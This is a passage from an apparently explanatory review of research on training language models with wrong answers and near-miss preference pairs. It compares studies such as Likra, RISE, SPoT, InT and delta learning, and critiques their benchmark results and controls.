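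Li and colleagues mostly used a loss that, unlike ordinary DPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens and keeps pushing until the chosen answer leads by about 42 per token. Ordinary DPO sums the log-probabilities and has almost no push left at a lead of about 0.3 per token. It produced a much smaller shift, and the model did not collapse even with three times the usual training. Under the averaged loss, the usual remedies only partly worked. With an imitation term, N-DPO or DPO-Positive, only 2 to 24 percent of the samples degenerated, but 71 to 81 percent of the probability that moved away from the model's earlier predictions still went to a single token.

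Near misses may weaken DPO's protection. The figure of 0.3 comes from spreading a total lead of about 50 over an average answer of 182 tokens. If two answers are identical except for their last ten tokens, the shared opening cancels and the whole lead has to come from those ten, at about 5 per token. That is far below 42 but above the 2.4 at which SimPO made the writing worse in Li and colleagues' tests. This is an extrapolation, and developers may stop training long before the lead reaches 50.

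Li and colleagues also compared 17 models trained on UltraFeedback in different ways. Two independent reward models scored each model's answers against the original model's. Models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to win this comparison less often, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. Similarly, some of the schoolchildren who studied errors got better at recognizing mistakes without getting better at fractions. A developer who trains on near misses should therefore test the answers the model writes as well as its ability to tell a near miss from the better answer.

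All these remedies are harder to apply when the chosen answer is wrong, as it often will be on frontier tasks. An imitation term then trains the model to repeat the errors in the chosen answer, while DPO-Positive and N-DPO discourage it from moving away from them. A fall in the probability of both answers might be welcome if a better answer became more likely. But Razin and colleagues could not say in general which long answers become more likely when the chosen one becomes less likely, and the loss function does not favor correct ones.

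## Do plausible wrong answers teach a language model more than correct ones?

Each wrong answer in a preference pair comes with a better one, so a developer can't add wrong answers alone. To measure what the wrong answers contribute, Hamdan and Yuret started two "heads" from the same language model. They trained one on questions with correct answers and the other, the negative head, on questions with wrong answers. Both heads learned by ordinary imitation, so the negative head learned to give wrong answers.

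The combined model, Likra, scores each option in a multiple-choice question by its log-probability under the positive head minus its log-probability under the negative head, and chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose the positive head gives "salt water" a probability of 0.25 and "table salt" 0.20. On its own, it would choose "salt water", which is wrong. If the negative head gives "salt water" 0.50 and "table salt" 0.10, the ratios of positive to negative probability are 0.5 and 2, so Likra chooses "table salt".

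Hamdan and Yuret used two tests, ARC and HellaSwag. ARC consists of grade-school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday activity.

| Model | Test | No fine-tuning | Correct answers | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
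| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

For ARC, Likra trained on 6,615 wrong answers as well as the 6,615 correct ones, which is twice as much data as SFT used. A better-matched comparison uses the original model as the positive head, so that all the fine-tuning is on wrong answers. This version also clearly beat SFT, with a learning curve much like that of the full Likra. Per example, the wrong answers raised accuracy more than the correct ones did.

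The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the two methods score options differently. SFT picks the option with the highest probability, while Likra divides by a second probability, and this division could help by itself. Some phrases are probable after almost any question, and dividing removes that advantage. A fairer control would divide the SFT model's probabilities by the original model's, which would show how much training on correct answers had raised each option. Hamdan and Yuret don't report this. (Each ARC test question also came with 25 correctly answered questions in the prompt, so even the version trained only on wrong answers saw some correct ones.)

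### The jump, and what might explain it

Most of the improvement came between 64 and 256 wrong answers, and going from 64 to 128 took only eight training steps. By contrast, each doubling of the number of correct answers added less than one percentage point on average. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers can't supply the facts needed for other questions, and that the training must therefore have brought out knowledge the model already had.

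That is plausible, but part of the jump may come from the scoring. When both heads are still the original model, every option scores exactly zero. The score means little until the heads have diverged, so we should expect some sudden improvement. This doesn't affect the final 81 percent.

Training on correct answers made correct answers to test questions more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The negative head made plausible wrong answers much more probable and correct answers less probable, although its fine-tuning data contained no correct answers. It had learned something about wrong answers that carried over to new questions.

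Hamdan and Yuret also compared the three kinds of wrong answer illustrated by the compound question ("salt water", "reduce the energy requirements" and "is playing the piano"). More plausible answers gave higher accuracy, but even unrelated ones from HellaSwag brought Likra to 70 percent on ARC, above the 66 percent for SFT. Since "is playing the piano" teaches no chemistry, one possible explanation is that a head trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question. Dividing by its probabilities would then leave a measure of how much the question favours each option.

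If so, only the difference between 70 and 81 percent is evidence that plausibility helps. The test also favors training on plausible wrong answers, because its own wrong options are also plausible. Training a negative head on such answers therefore trains it for exactly what the test requires.

### Knowledge of the subject, or of how wrong options are written

A negative head could also succeed by recognizing a writing style. This is a serious problem for HellaSwag, because people wrote the right endings and a language model generated the wrong ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, used the original GPT to generate the wrong endings and kept those that other models had difficulty rejecting. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the original GPT as far behind later models.

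Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it reached 87 percent on HellaSwag (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). Likra's 96 percent is therefore weak evidence that wrong endings teach common sense, since most of that score could come from a head that had learned to recognize GPT's prose.

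ARC has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also reports better-than-chance results on ARC without the questions, even when "I don't know" was an option.

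Answer options can reveal a good deal about a question's subject, so such success doesn't have to come from style. Balepur and colleagues had one model guess the missing ARC question from its options and then answer its own guess. In 43 cases, the model chose the right answer after guessing a question that one of the options answered, and 42 percent of those guessed questions had the same meaning as the original.

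The "irrelevant" answers in Hamdan and Yuret's experiment help to separate the two explanations. They were wrong answers to other ARC questions, so they had the same style as the plausible ones but did not fit the question. They did not work as well as the plausible answers, which suggests that plausibility added something beyond style on ARC. Training a negative head on the wrong options without any questions would test this more directly.

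None of this shows that a model would write better answers. Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple choice because the two-head design makes it hard to generate text, and they suggest using Likra to check existing answers. Li and colleagues found that a model trained with ranking losses can get better at telling answers apart while its own writing gets worse. However, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) offers some evidence from ordinary training, reporting that well-designed wrong options substantially improve reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions.

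### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

Multiple-choice tests come with wrong answers, but someone has to produce wrong written solutions. The easy way is to sample many solutions from a model and keep those with the wrong final answer. Some will be near misses, but others will be far off. Di, Han and colleagues (*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, 2026) instead trained a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

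The writer was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers over correct ones. A solution in the wrong format earned −1, which kept the writer from being rewarded for leaving out its answer. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earned 1 point plus two bonuses, one from a judge model for coherent reasoning and one from a reward model trained to prefer correct solutions. A correct solution earned only the coherence bonus. The writer therefore earned the most for coherent solutions that had wrong answers but still scored highly with the reward model.

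The writer's wrong solutions were plausible enough that the reward model scored one at 3.34 and the correct solution at 3.21. Their errors were mostly false facts and misapplied theorems or definitions, whereas ordinary wrong samples mostly had faulty logic. But they are not necessarily near misses in Winston's sense. The writer produces each one from scratch, so it can differ from a correct solution in many places, unlike a solution edited at a single step.

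Di and colleagues then used DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as chosen answers and the writer's solutions as rejected ones. They tested three models on five mathematics benchmarks, ARC, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average of the seven scores. (The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
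|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then imitation of wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong samples | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO with a writer rewarded by a judge model | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| RL, then DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible wrong solutions gave the best average for all three models, and they were the only kind that improved on RL for all three. But the gains over RL were small, at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03 over "RL-trained models" matches the gap to the imitation baseline, not to RL alone. For the larger Qwen model, the whole gain came from ARC, and the average of the other six scores fell slightly. That model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.0 to 14.7 percent, or about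 one more problem out of 30.

(The imitation baseline follows *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which reports that models can generalize better to new subjects after imitating wrong reasoning. This is less strange than it sounds, since a solution with a wrong answer can contain many good steps. In Di and colleagues' tests, however, it lowered the average for all three models.)

The study can't show that wrong solutions teach more than correct ones, because no model was trained further on the correct solutions alone. It is better suited to comparing kinds of wrong solution, since the chosen answers came from the same source in each DPO run. Training with plausible ones beat training with ordinary samples by 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points. The 5-point gap calls for caution because the smaller Qwen model scored only 21 percent on GPQA after DPO with ordinary samples. Guessing among four options would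 give 25 percent, so the training may have damaged how the model gives its answers.

Di and colleagues provide stronger evidence in their ablations, which removed parts of the writer's reward. They applied DPO to the larger Qwen model without RL first. With the full reward, the model's average on the five mathematics tests rose from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the reward model's bonus, the average fell to 32.3, so training on less convincing mistakes made the model worse. Without the format rule, it fell to 31.5. When the writer no longer had to be wrong, it fell to 27.0, presumably because many of the rejected solutions were then correct.

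### Adding wrong solutions to problems a model can already solve

Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem if all the model's attempts succeed. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the signal by adding wrong solutions. They selected about 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, and during training they made two of the eight solutions wrong.

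The researchers produced the wrong solutions in three ways. They changed only the final answer of a correct solution, had the model continue a given opening towards a chosen wrong answer, or instructed it to write a wrong solution from scratch. They also tried "zero padding", which adds imaginary scores of zero to the group. The correct solutions then score above average, but the model is not trained on any wrong ones.

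| What the training added | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Openings continued towards a wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Wrong solutions written from scratch | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Two imaginary zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three imaginary zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |

The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. Solutions written from scratch did best on both models. They also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score, but only from 25.0 to 25.6.

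Changing the final answer creates the smallest difference, yet it gave the worst result of the three methods. On the 2025 AIME, it cut the larger model's score from 27.4 to 4.0 percent. This is probably because this kind of reinforcement learning lowers the probability of every token in a low-scoring solution, and nearly all of these tokens were good reasoning. DPO would have cancelled the effect of the shared reasoning if the original solution had been the chosen answer. The altered solution also contains no mistake that a student or a model would naturally make, because its last line contradicts the rest.

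For a near miss to be useful, the training method has to direct the penalty at the small difference between the wrong answer and the correct one, and the error should be one the model might make.

Zero padding is the closest thing in these studies to a control with only correct answers. With two imaginary zeros, the paper's formula gives each correct solution a weight of 0.47, similar to the 0.54 it gives when the group has two real wrong solutions and six correct ones. The control also has more correct solutions. Yet the larger model scored 32.9 with the zeros and 41.2 with the wrong solutions. The evidence is weaker for the smaller model, whose score with three zeros came within a point of its score with the wrong solutions.

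Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on correct solutions written by a larger model, which made the two models slightly worse. But the models could already solve these problems, so they had little to learn from correct solutions.

### Penalizing wrong answers alone

The most extreme version of the idea trains a model only on its wrong answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had models attempt 7,500 mathematics problems and checked the results. One training run only raised the probability of correct attempts, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. They compared these runs with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that do both.

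The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once when given 1 or 256 attempts. MATH consists of competition problems like those used in training, and AIME problems are harder.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
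| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

When given one attempt per test problem, a model trained only on wrong attempts did nearly as well as models trained with the standard methods. With 256 attempts per problem, it matched or beat them, while a model trained only on correct attempts did worse than before training. Zhu and colleagues explain that rewarding a correct solution makes the model repeat it and try other approaches less often, including some that are also correct.

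Their analysis of the update also shows how a penalty can lead to right answers. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3 and "2" 0.1, and it writes "6", which is wrong. The penalty lowers the score of "6" and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so "7" gains three times as much as "2". This helps if "7" is right, but the penalty contains no information about which alternative is right, so that information has to come from what the model has already learned.

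Models differ greatly in how often they can recognize a right answer they failed to produce. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Llama-3.1-8B reliably picked the right option for 60 percent of the questions it had answered wrongly in its own words, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B did so for 6 percent. Penalties for wrong answers, used alone, would probably help the smaller model far less.

Zhu and colleagues did not train every method on the same amount of data. Each batch had 8,192 attempts, and the split between correct and wrong depended on how well the model was doing. The methods that used only correct or only wrong attempts therefore trained on fewer attempts than PPO and GRPO, which makes the result for wrong attempts more impressive. However, the wrong attempts were not selected as near misses, and the checker needed the correct answer to every problem to identify them. The model also got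 worse when training on wrong attempts alone continued for hundreds of steps. Correct attempts did contribute something, because giving them a small weight prevented this decline.

Within months, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved when trained on wrong attempts alone, but less than with correct and wrong attempts together. A second model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, got worse with either kind alone. The third, Qwen3-8B-Base, did not improve steadily on wrong attempts and eventually produced garbled text, because penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones replaced them.

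Training on correct attempts alone also led Qwen3-8B-Base to start guessing answers without working them out. Tang and colleagues got the best results from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new problems when they gave wrong attempts twice the weight of correct ones. Their evidence supports weighting wrong attempts heavily, but not leaving out the correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation may not carry over to methods that both reward and penalise answers either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured whether each part of an update moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. When training used only penalties, they moved the model towards those answers throughout. In DPO, on prompts like those in the training data, the chosen answers accounted for most of this movement and the rejected ones had no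 clear effect. On a related but different set of prompts, the rejected answers first moved the model away from its final answers and only later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly counteracted the rewards, which may keep the model exploring.

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) builds a much broader argument on Zhu and colleagues' result. Cheng argues that a factual error is an error in any context, whereas which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why. Errors can therefore in principle be listed, Cheng says, and each prohibition narrows the range of possible answers until almost anything left is acceptable. Cheng concludes that developers should focus on what people reject, although qualities such as helpfulness and creativity may still need positive examples.

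The paper has no new experiments, and its central claim fits mathematics poorly. An equation such as 3(x − 2) = 12 has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones, so listing the errors is harder than giving the answer. Penalizing an error also shifts its probability to other outputs, which in Tang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base were gibberish.

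## Making two answers differ only at the error

To get a preference pair, developers often have a model answer the same question twice and let a checker or a judge pick the better answer. The worse answer is rarely a near miss. Suppose one solution to 3(x − 2) = 12 starts by dividing both sides by 3 and correctly reaches x = 6, while the other expands the bracket to 3x − 2 and goes wrong. The two share only their first line, so DPO cancels that line and lowers the probability of everything else in the second solution, including the harmless decision to expand. The model could satisfy the loss by learning to divide first, and would still make the same mistake whenever it had to expand a bracket.

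Attempts at hard problems are far longer than this. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on olympiad-level mathematics. Its attempts averaged nearly 7,000 tokens, and in well over half of the failed ones the first error came after the fiftieth step. Replacing the faulty step usually took fewer than 200 tokens. If the whole attempt is labeled wrong, training therefore lowers the probability of thousands of tokens, few of which are at fault.

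Two attempts by a model that uses tools can differ in even more ways. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to check facts by searching for evidence, lists differences in the number of searches, the documents found, the way the model splits up a text and the length of the attempt.

### Good reasoning in failed attempts

This matters more because many failed attempts are partly right. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, cut attempts off after 90 percent of the reasoning and had the model finish them again. A substantial fraction of the failed attempts, especially the short ones, turned out to be on the right path. But when the original attempt at a hard problem was short and correct, only 74 percent of the new endings were correct on average, which suggests that some of the original answers were guesses.

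Qian and colleagues then replaced each attempt's score in reinforcement learning with the average score of eight new endings. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 89.6 to 95.4 percent on the 2026 AIME, compared with 91.5 percent for ordinary GRPO. They picked each method's best checkpoint by its AIME scores, so both results are biased upward, and the difference between the methods is about one problem out of 30. When the new endings started after 99 percent of the reasoning, the model reached only 90.6 percent, because the text before the cut often already contained the answer. Keeping a quarter or less of the reasoning made the model worse than before training.

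Other failures become hard to recover from after a certain point. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows failed AIME attempts by Qwen3-4B in which the model often recovered if it restarted before that point, but hardly ever if it restarted later. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that a model could recover from some failures by continuing from the last sound passage, while other failures persisted. In either case, good reasoning precedes the error, and ideally both answers in a pair would contain that reasoning.

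### Cutting a wrong solution at the bad step

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to focus the penalty on the error in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had the model continue each wrong solution from every step, to estimate how likely the model still was to reach the right answer from there. They cut the solution off after the first step where this estimate was lowest, which they call the "first pit", and used what was left as the rejected answer. The chosen answer was a complete correct solution.

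With two 7-billion-parameter models, training on random pairs of correct and wrong solutions did no better than SFT. Training on pairs whose wrong solutions were cut off at the pit matched SFT on about eight times as many synthetic problems, which is the eight-fold gain in the paper's title. But imitating the model's own correct solutions gave a factor of two by itself, so the wrong steps contributed a factor of about four. The eight-fold figure also counts only problems, not the compute used to sample the continuations.

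Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO can, in effect, give credit to individual steps if the two answers share an opening and differ in the next step. According to their algorithm as written, though, the pairs in their main experiments don't share an opening, so those results are better evidence for ending the rejected answer at the error than for giving both answers the same opening.

Setlur and colleagues also found that training on too many correct solutions can make a model worse. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts a solution with a wrong step if the final answer is still right. When they added such steps to correct solutions written by an SFT model, a model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the SFT model and often produced more of these bad steps.

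### Putting an error into a correct step

The most direct way to make a close pair is to insert an error into a correct solution. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a model do this to its own solutions, a method they call RISE. The model solves each problem five times, and one correct and one wrong solution form an ordinary pair. The model then rewrites individual steps of the correct solution to include a specified type of error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term, changing about ten tokens. The correct step becomes the chosen answer and the altered step the rejected answer, both after the same earlier steps. The comparison ends at that step, so it never penalizes later lines that follow correctly from the error.

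RISE, which trains on both ordinary pairs and near misses made by damaging steps, raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 52.2 to 59.9 percent. Training on either kind alone reached about 58 percent, so the near misses were no better than ordinary pairs. The combined training also had twice as many pairs per problem, but more data is probably not the whole explanation, because adding further damaged steps lowered this model's score.

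Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors that remained after training, and found that RISE had reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, while ordinary DPO had not. RISE did not help a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 4 of 30 problems both before and after training. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that small slips were not the reason the model failed these problems.

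Errors produced on request can also be unnatural. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes models that were supposed to reproduce the reasoning behind a student's wrong answer. In one case, the model correctly reached 18 and then changed its calculation for no reason to get the required 36. RISE avoids one cause of this problem because it does not require a particular wrong answer. It also uses types of error that Xu and colleagues found in the models' own solutions.

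### Correcting a wrong answer

Developers can also start from a real mistake and repair it. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts while changing as little as possible. They used each revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. For comparison, they also had GPT-4-turbo write answers from scratch.

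They trained with several losses, including one of their own, APO-zero. DPO rewards only the difference between the two answers, whereas APO-zero has separate terms for raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's. The table shows the gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. The first number is for the June 2024 questions and the second is for August 2024.

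| Chosen and rejected answer | DPO | APO-zero | Imitation of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision, Llama's original | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | 0.65 / 2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer, Llama's answer | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| Better and worse of two Llama answers | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.65 / 4.20 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both of the first two rows, so the large gap between those rows under DPO and APO-zero is good evidence that closeness helps. But with imitation, GPT-4-turbo's own answers do better than its revisions, so an answer that is good to imitate can be a poor choice for a pair.

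The gap between 7.65 and 0.55 shrinks to less than one point on the August questions, so the loss may matter much less than that gap suggests. All these figures also come from the best of 18 checkpoints. Under DPO, the revisions did no better than ordinary pairs of Llama answers.

One reason may be that the revisions changed a lot more than the errors. On average, a revision and its original shared 43 percent of their combined vocabulary, compared with 39 percent for two separate Llama answers. In the paper's example, GPT-4-turbo corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a list from two to three, but also adds a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. Its instructions were to make answers clearer and more engaging as well as correct, which invites such additions.

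In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) collected Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro change only the incorrect steps. They discarded a pair if more than 60 percent of the corrected solution was new, which is still a loose limit, and kept about 4,000 pairs. Their method, SPoT, uses a loss that treats the two solutions separately, falling when the corrected one becomes more probable than it was before training and when the wrong one becomes less probable.

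| Training of Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics tests | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Imitation of Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 41.8 |
| Imitation of corrected solutions | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| SPoT's simpler loss, corrected solutions only | 45.3 | 48.9 |
| SPoT's simpler loss, both solutions | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| SPoT's full loss, both solutions | 52.1 | 53.3 |

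The average gain was 6.2 points, but it would be 3.9 without one test, the game Connect Four, where the score rose from 10.9 to 36.0. Nearly all of DPO's gain came from the same game, and DPO hardly improved mathematics scores.

The two rows for the simpler loss are the best evidence in these studies that near misses add something to correct examples. Both runs trained on the same corrected solutions and differed only in a second term that lowered the probability of the wrong ones. That term added 6.2 points in mathematics and 3.9 overall, although Lin and Han made this comparison with only one model.

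Their explanation is that a corrected solution shares most of its text with the wrong one, so making the corrected one more probable also makes the wrong one more probable. They measured this effect when they trained on the corrected solutions alone. A correct example that closely resembles a common mistake may therefore need to be paired with that mistake in training.

Closer pairs helped here too. With 2,000 pairs and SPoT's full loss, the model averaged 50.4 when the chosen answers were corrections and 45.2 when Gemini had written them from scratch. Some of this difference may be due to Gemini's writing style.

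Stricter methods hold more fixed between the two answers. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) prompts a model to copy the correct opening word for word and fix only what is wrong. *BOUND* (2026) compares two next moves by a search agent given the same question, history and evidence. *EAVer* copies an entire attempt and changes only the incorrect verdicts on whether a claim has support. Pairs that differ only at the error can still form a misleading pattern together. If every correction changed "supported" to "unsupported", the model could learn to answer "unsupported" more often regardless of the evidence. *EAVer* therefore uses similar numbers of corrections in each direction.

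*Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), a method for problems with diagrams, finds where to change a wrong answer without writing a corrected one. A teacher model receives the reference solution and an instruction to make the smallest possible edits, then estimates how probable each token in the student's wrong answer is. Tokens that a minimal correction would keep should remain probable, so low estimates show where to make changes.

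### Replacing one step

In InT, Yang and colleagues gave the model a failed attempt and a reference solution, and told it to find the first wrong step and write a single step to replace it. They left later errors alone, since these often follow from the first, and discarded any replacement that revealed the final answer.

The researchers tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times. For each problem, the model wrote 32 continuations from different starting points.

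| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| Steps before the first error | 31 |
| The same steps and the original wrong step | 29 |
| The same steps and a replacement written without a reference solution | 47 |
| The same steps and a replacement written with a reference solution | 80 |

Removing the wrong step hardly helped, so the difficulty was finding the right step. Good reasoning before an error is also not enough on problems this hard, because the model did slightly better when it started over than when it continued from that reasoning.

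The training that follows uses no preference pairs. The model learns to imitate the correct steps before the error and the replacement step, but is never trained to avoid the wrong step. The mistake only determines where a correct step is needed. In one comparison, the model solved 202 of 235 problems when trained this way, but only 111 when it also imitated the rest of each successful solution. Yang and colleagues think that imitating the endings leads the model to explore less.

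After further reinforcement learning, the model averaged 34.9 on four held-out mathematics tests, compared with 32.0 for reinforcement learning alone and 25.1 before training. The paper reports a larger advantage because its averages include the training problems. When the model first imitated complete reference solutions, instead of learning one correct step in its own attempt, it reached only 21.2.

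*EDIT* (2026) tested how much it matters to find the right step, using models that grade students' answers. Each time, a model rewrote one step of an incorrect assessment and made four new attempts to finish it. For history answers, at least one attempt reached the right mark in 22.0 percent of cases when the method chose the step, and in 16.6 percent when the step was random but in a similar position. For biology the figures were 33.5 and 30.0 percent. Finding the error helped, but a rewrite in the wrong place, with four more tries, achieved most of the same result. (*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds the same comparison into reinforcement learning, with new attempts that start either just before the error the model identifies or at a random point.)

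### Why similar pairs can also do damage

These methods try to make the two answers as alike as possible, whereas Razin and colleagues advise choosing pairs whose answers clearly differ. The table compares their refusal experiment with the three methods that use close pairs.

| Study | Who wrote the chosen and rejected answers | How the study measured similarity | Result with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
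| Razin and colleagues | The model wrote both | The model's internal vectors | Both models refused less often |
| Xu and colleagues | The model wrote both | Edit distance | MATH rose by about 6 points with damaged steps alone |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo revised the model's answer | Shared words and edit distance | MixEval-Hard rose by 0.55 or 5.05 points |
| Lin and Han | Gemini corrected the model's answer | Longest sequence of text in common | Mathematics rose by 0.1 points |

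*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out that even the papers that attribute likelihood displacement to similar pairs measure similarity in different ways. But the conflict remains. The length-adjusted CHES score is zero for two identical answers, and it cannot be above zero if the two answers' average vectors are equally large. A near miss would therefore score close to the maximum, and the filter from the refusal experiment would probably discard it.

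How the two answers differ explains the conflict better than who wrote them, since the model wrote both answers in the refusal experiment and in RISE. DPO trains on the difference between the answers. In RISE that difference is an error, but in most of the refusal pairs it had nothing to do with whether to refuse. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose the preferred answer at random from two of the same type, so the damage didn't depend on the labels being informative. Refusals also fell when they trained only on pairs in which both answers complied.

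The choice of loss explains some of the remaining differences. Xu and colleagues added a small imitation term that applies only when the chosen answer has become less probable than before training. Without it, accuracy on MATH fell only from 59.9 to 59.4 percent, so the term mattered little even for nearly identical pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found that adding an imitation term roughly halved DPO's scores on general preference data. In RISE, the chosen steps were safer to imitate because they came from solutions with the right final answer.

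It is unclear why DPO worked with RISE's pairs but barely improved mathematical performance with Lin and Han's. Lin and Han found that the chosen answers stopped gaining probability late in DPO training, while the rejected ones kept losing it. Their pairs continue to the end of the solution, so DPO can lower the loss by making any of the later wrong lines less probable, whereas a RISE pair ends at the damaged step. But the two studies also used different models and settings, and RISE's errors were artificial slips while Lin and Han's were real mistakes. None of the four studies kept the answers equally similar and varied only whether they differed by an error, which would be the most direct test of the explanation given here.

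## Learning from two flawed answers

Most methods for making close pairs rely on a checker, a reference solution or a stronger model to supply a right answer. Delta learning needs only two flawed answers, with the less flawed one marked as chosen. Geng and colleagues use "delta" to mean how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one.

Every answer first gets a quality score, on whatever scale the developer cares about. The delta learning hypothesis is that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it makes the model worse or at best doesn't help, but preference fine-tuning on the same pair makes the model better than the chosen answer.

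This only claims that such pairs exist, so a failed experiment can't refute it. The useful question is which pairs have these properties.

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Imitating the chosen answer in each pair lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

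### Three headings over two

The next experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Nobody would want this definition in practice, but it made the quality gap easy to control. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
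| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, as one would expect. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Two controls show that the direction of the preference caused this. When Geng and colleagues trained the model to prefer two headings to three, the headings almost disappeared. When both answers had three headings, the number changed little.

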